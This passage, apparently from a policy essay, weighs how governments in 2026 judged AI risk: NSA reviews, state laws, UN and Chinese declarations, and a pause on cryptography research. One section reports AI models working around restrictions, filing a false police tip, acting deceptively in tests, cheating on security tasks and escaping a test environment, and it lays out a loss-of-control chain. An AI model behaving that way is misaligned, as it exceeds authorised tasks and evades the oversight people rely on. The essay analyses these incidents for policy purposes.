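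In private, the government has intervened much more. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot tell what evidence triggers a rejection or what it costs. Stern and Wiener complained in 2006 that military and intelligence measures escaped the review that ordinary regulations receive. If VandeHei is right, part of AI regulation now also escapes that review.

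In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that delayed notification of incidents would "not be tolerated", and one of them is building a reporting system.

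No statute backs that warning. AI chief executives have signed an accord with the White House that Trump calls "morally binding". A year earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, judged that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough as transparency became more costly for the companies.

Congress has a more formal option in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make the approach of SB 53 and RAISE federal law and create an emergency power to shut AI systems down. Congress could create that power without deciding that a shutdown was needed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would exclude CAISI and give enforcement to a new under secretary of commerce.

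### Declarations in New York and Beijing

At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. A UN-backed scientific panel had warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the superintelligence race, but wanted enforceable measures.

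The declaration shows little about how much evidence its signatories require, because they give up almost nothing by signing it. Finland and Norway, for example, have no frontier developers to restrain. A country would show far more about the evidence it requires by closing its market to noncompliant companies, as Aguirre proposes.

China has moved further in its language and perhaps in its plans. According to the Chinese outlet ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,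 could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

American opponents of restriction often assume that China would use any pause to take the lead. The party essay makes that assumption a little less certain because, having published it, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a proposal for mutual limits. But the essay is not binding, and the standards do not yet exist. Binding standards that slowed a leading Chinese developer would be much better evidence.

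### The request to pause cryptography research

In the cryptography case, the US government responded to concrete evidence. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

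The government then gave the public two different assessments. On December 2 the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Still, a bank could learn little more about the danger from this wording than President Ford could learn about swine flu from "strong possibility".

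Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that they planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

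Suppose a six-month pause cost the companies 100 million dollars, and a sudden failure of widely used encryption would cost 1 trillion. The pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that failure by as little as 1 in 10,000. Officials could also lift the pause at any time, but nobody could recall a stolen method. Goldwasser argues, however, that a pause might raise the chance of failure by leaving defenders ignorant of flaws that others go on to find, and no estimate of the cost can show whether it would.

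Part of the conflict disappears once officials separate knowing that a weakness exists from knowing how to exploit it. Defenders gain most from learning that the weakness exists, because they can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, while attackers gain most from the method. The companies disclosed the weakness but withheld the method, which gave defenders much of the benefit. However, they named no affected algorithm, so a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the switch itself, since organizations needed to make it anyway because of quantum computers.

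Expected value combined with option value explains the NSA's request better than Cheney's rule does. The NSA did not need that rule to justify the request, because the companies had reported actual results and intelligence officials specifically feared that China would steal those results.

| Case | Evidence that prompted or would satisfy the government | Who bears the cost | Reversible? | Nearest position |
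|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Demonstrated risk | The public, if the danger is real | Yes; a new law was in force 15 months later | Unfounded probabilities should not guide policy |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A foreseeable risk, with no stated probability | The largest developers | Yes, by ordinary legislation | Weak precaution |
| EU duties | A model's computing power | Developers of the largest models | Slowly, because the Act is hard to amend | Stronger precaution |
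| Override of state laws (proposed) | Proof of danger before restriction | The public, if the danger is real | Yes, but states lose time | Unfounded probabilities should not guide policy |
| UN declaration | Expert warnings and one incident | Almost nobody | Yes | Weak precaution |
| China's planned standards | Not stated | Chinese developers | Not yet known | Weak precaution |
| Cryptography request | Actual discoveries | The companies, and perhaps defenders | The pause is, but a theft would not be | Expected value |

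None of these governments has fully applied the one percent doctrine to AI. They adopted low-burden measures on little evidence, while the one request to stop a line of research followed a discovery. An expected-value analyst would recommend roughly this pattern, although no government appears to have done the calculation.

### How speculative the scenarios still are

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Stan describes another case, in which an Anthropic test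 model submitted visa applications. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

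Loss of control requires a chain of events in which a system acts without permission, gets around the barriers meant to stop it, hides this from the people monitoring it, keeps running after they try to shut it down, and does damage they cannot contain. The events of 2026 leave no reasonable doubt about the first two steps. Models acted without permission and defeated barriers outside the laboratory, and in the Hugging Face case one broke into another company. There is some evidence of concealment. The shelved model was deceptive in tests, and Williams notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on security tasks.

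Neither company's account supports the rest of the chain. Anthropic could end the problem by cutting off internet access, and OpenAI could keep its model off the market. A two-month delay in noticing a false tip shows poor monitoring, but the model was not resisting anyone who tried to stop it. These incidents also provide almost no evidence about whether a novice could get the materials for a pathogen. The cryptography findings are more directly relevant to infrastructure failure, because many systems depend on the same mathematics and one flaw could expose them all.

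An incident should change a government's estimate of the danger only if it was more likely under one view than under the other. In the two-period example, at odds of 1 in 10, evidence was enough to justify the halt if it was 1.9 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The Hugging Face break-in may not meet that threshold, because a skeptic could also have expected it. OpenAI was deliberately testing the model's hacking abilities, and a very capable hacking model might escape a badly built test environment whether or not later systems could defeat every attempt to regain control.

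The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. It is worrying that a newer model got worse at something developers badly want to improve, but a test caught the problem before release, which is reassuring as long as the company keeps its standards when delays become more expensive. Anthropic's report would be more useful if it gave the number of unintended actions per thousand tasks for each model, so officials could see whether the problem was growing.

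### The charge of neglect

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts on AI, the states have both a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. By this argument, the neglect is the federal government's, and its attempts to override state laws look worse because they would take power away from the governments that have acted.

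Others who make the charge have held office. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other party wrote that Washington lacked urgency and had no strong plan. He thinks governments have left undone the steps that both parties could accept. His complaint cannot be that they have failed to stop AI, since he also objected to a pause on superintelligence. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes an AI risks council in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The council would send a weekly assessment to a single senior White House official.

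In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that the United States and China are in an arms race that neither will slow, and that this increasingly puts speed ahead of safety. Aguirre proposes the strictest measures. He wants licenses that require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop or release it, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

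The charge is convincing when applied to reporting and emergency planning, which cost little and would have been justified before any of the incidents. Federal law still did not require developers to report a break-in like the one in July. The evidence for Aguirre's program is much weaker. The guarantee he wants from developers amounts to the strong precautionary principle, and no developer could honestly give it. His statement that companies "have already lost control of their products" also mistakes the first step in the chain for the last.

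### The case against restriction

Opponents of regulation believe it would create dangers of its own. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large AI companies can afford compliance departments, and rules that only they can meet would protect them from smaller rivals. Lehane called the New York and California laws "landmark" legislation even though OpenAI would have to obey both, which could support this suspicion. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

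Newsom worried about losing innovation and thought California should not give up "the promise of this technology" unnecessarily. Other opponents add that legislators forecast technology badly and that officials may enforce broad laws unfairly. The federal government's main argument is competition. Williams reports that Trump defended Jensen Huang's return as head of the chipmaker Nvidia partly on the grounds that Huang's leadership was vital in the race with China. Rogoff points out that Chinese companies have made advanced models widely available as open source, so people may soon be able to download an equivalent of any model an American regulator restricts.

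In reply to three critics of SB 1047 and RAISE, including Ball, the Institute for Law & AI argued that their objections were not exactly wrong but did not support their conclusion. It said both bills were better than most AI bills on the points the critics cared about, and it expected worse laws or none if the bills failed. This was too pessimistic for California, where the bill that followed SB 1047 was narrower and arguably better designed. The prediction may still hold after a disaster, when legislators would have little time to design a law.

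The argument that regulation is too burdensome is strongest against a halt or a licensing system, where a mistake could delay a useful medicine by years. It is much weaker against SB 53, because a company with billions in revenue can afford to write a safety framework. Opponents who think even that costs more than it saves should be able to estimate the cost.

### Evidence that would show either error

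Whether officials overreacted to a risk or neglected it depends on what they knew, so investigators can't tell which happened only from whether a disaster followed. They will need records of what officials believed and what options they had. The 9/11 Commission could identify neglect because it had evidence of both the warnings and the unused remedies.

For AI, the clearest sign of neglect would be a serious incident that followed reported near misses of the same kind, when a cheap remedy was available. An early test is the Super Intelligence Force's deadline in February 2027. If it passes without a legal duty to report incidents, and a company then hides one that would have warned others, officials will not be able to say that nobody had raised the problem. Even without any harm, a government would be neglecting the danger if it still relied on independent testing after testers had repeatedly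 failed to find dangerous abilities that researchers had planted in models.

Overreaction is easier to detect when a government restricts one developer but not another. Suppose the NSA holds back a model, and eight months later another developer releases an equally capable one for anyone to download. Officials could watch what people do with it. If little harm follows, and defenders did nothing useful with the eight months, the restriction probably did more harm than good. But if defenders used the time to repair their systems, the delay may be why little harm followed.

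Later evidence will test the cryptography request in a similar way. If researchers abroad publish the same weaknesses while most organizations are still using the old standards, Goldwasser's side will have a strong argument that the pause hurt defenders. If investigators find that a foreign service tried to steal the methods and failed because few people had access, the NSA's caution will look justified. Either finding would be stronger evidence if the agency had recorded beforehand how likely it thought a theft was and how long it expected the switch to the new standards to take.

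The state laws will leave a more public record. California's emergency office could count how many of the summaries it receives tell officials something they did not know, and how often anyone acts on them. If the summaries contained nothing new for several years and compliance costs were high, that would suggest the law was a mistake, though one that is easy to repeal. If the summaries described growing dangers and the legislature did nothing, that would be evidence of neglect.
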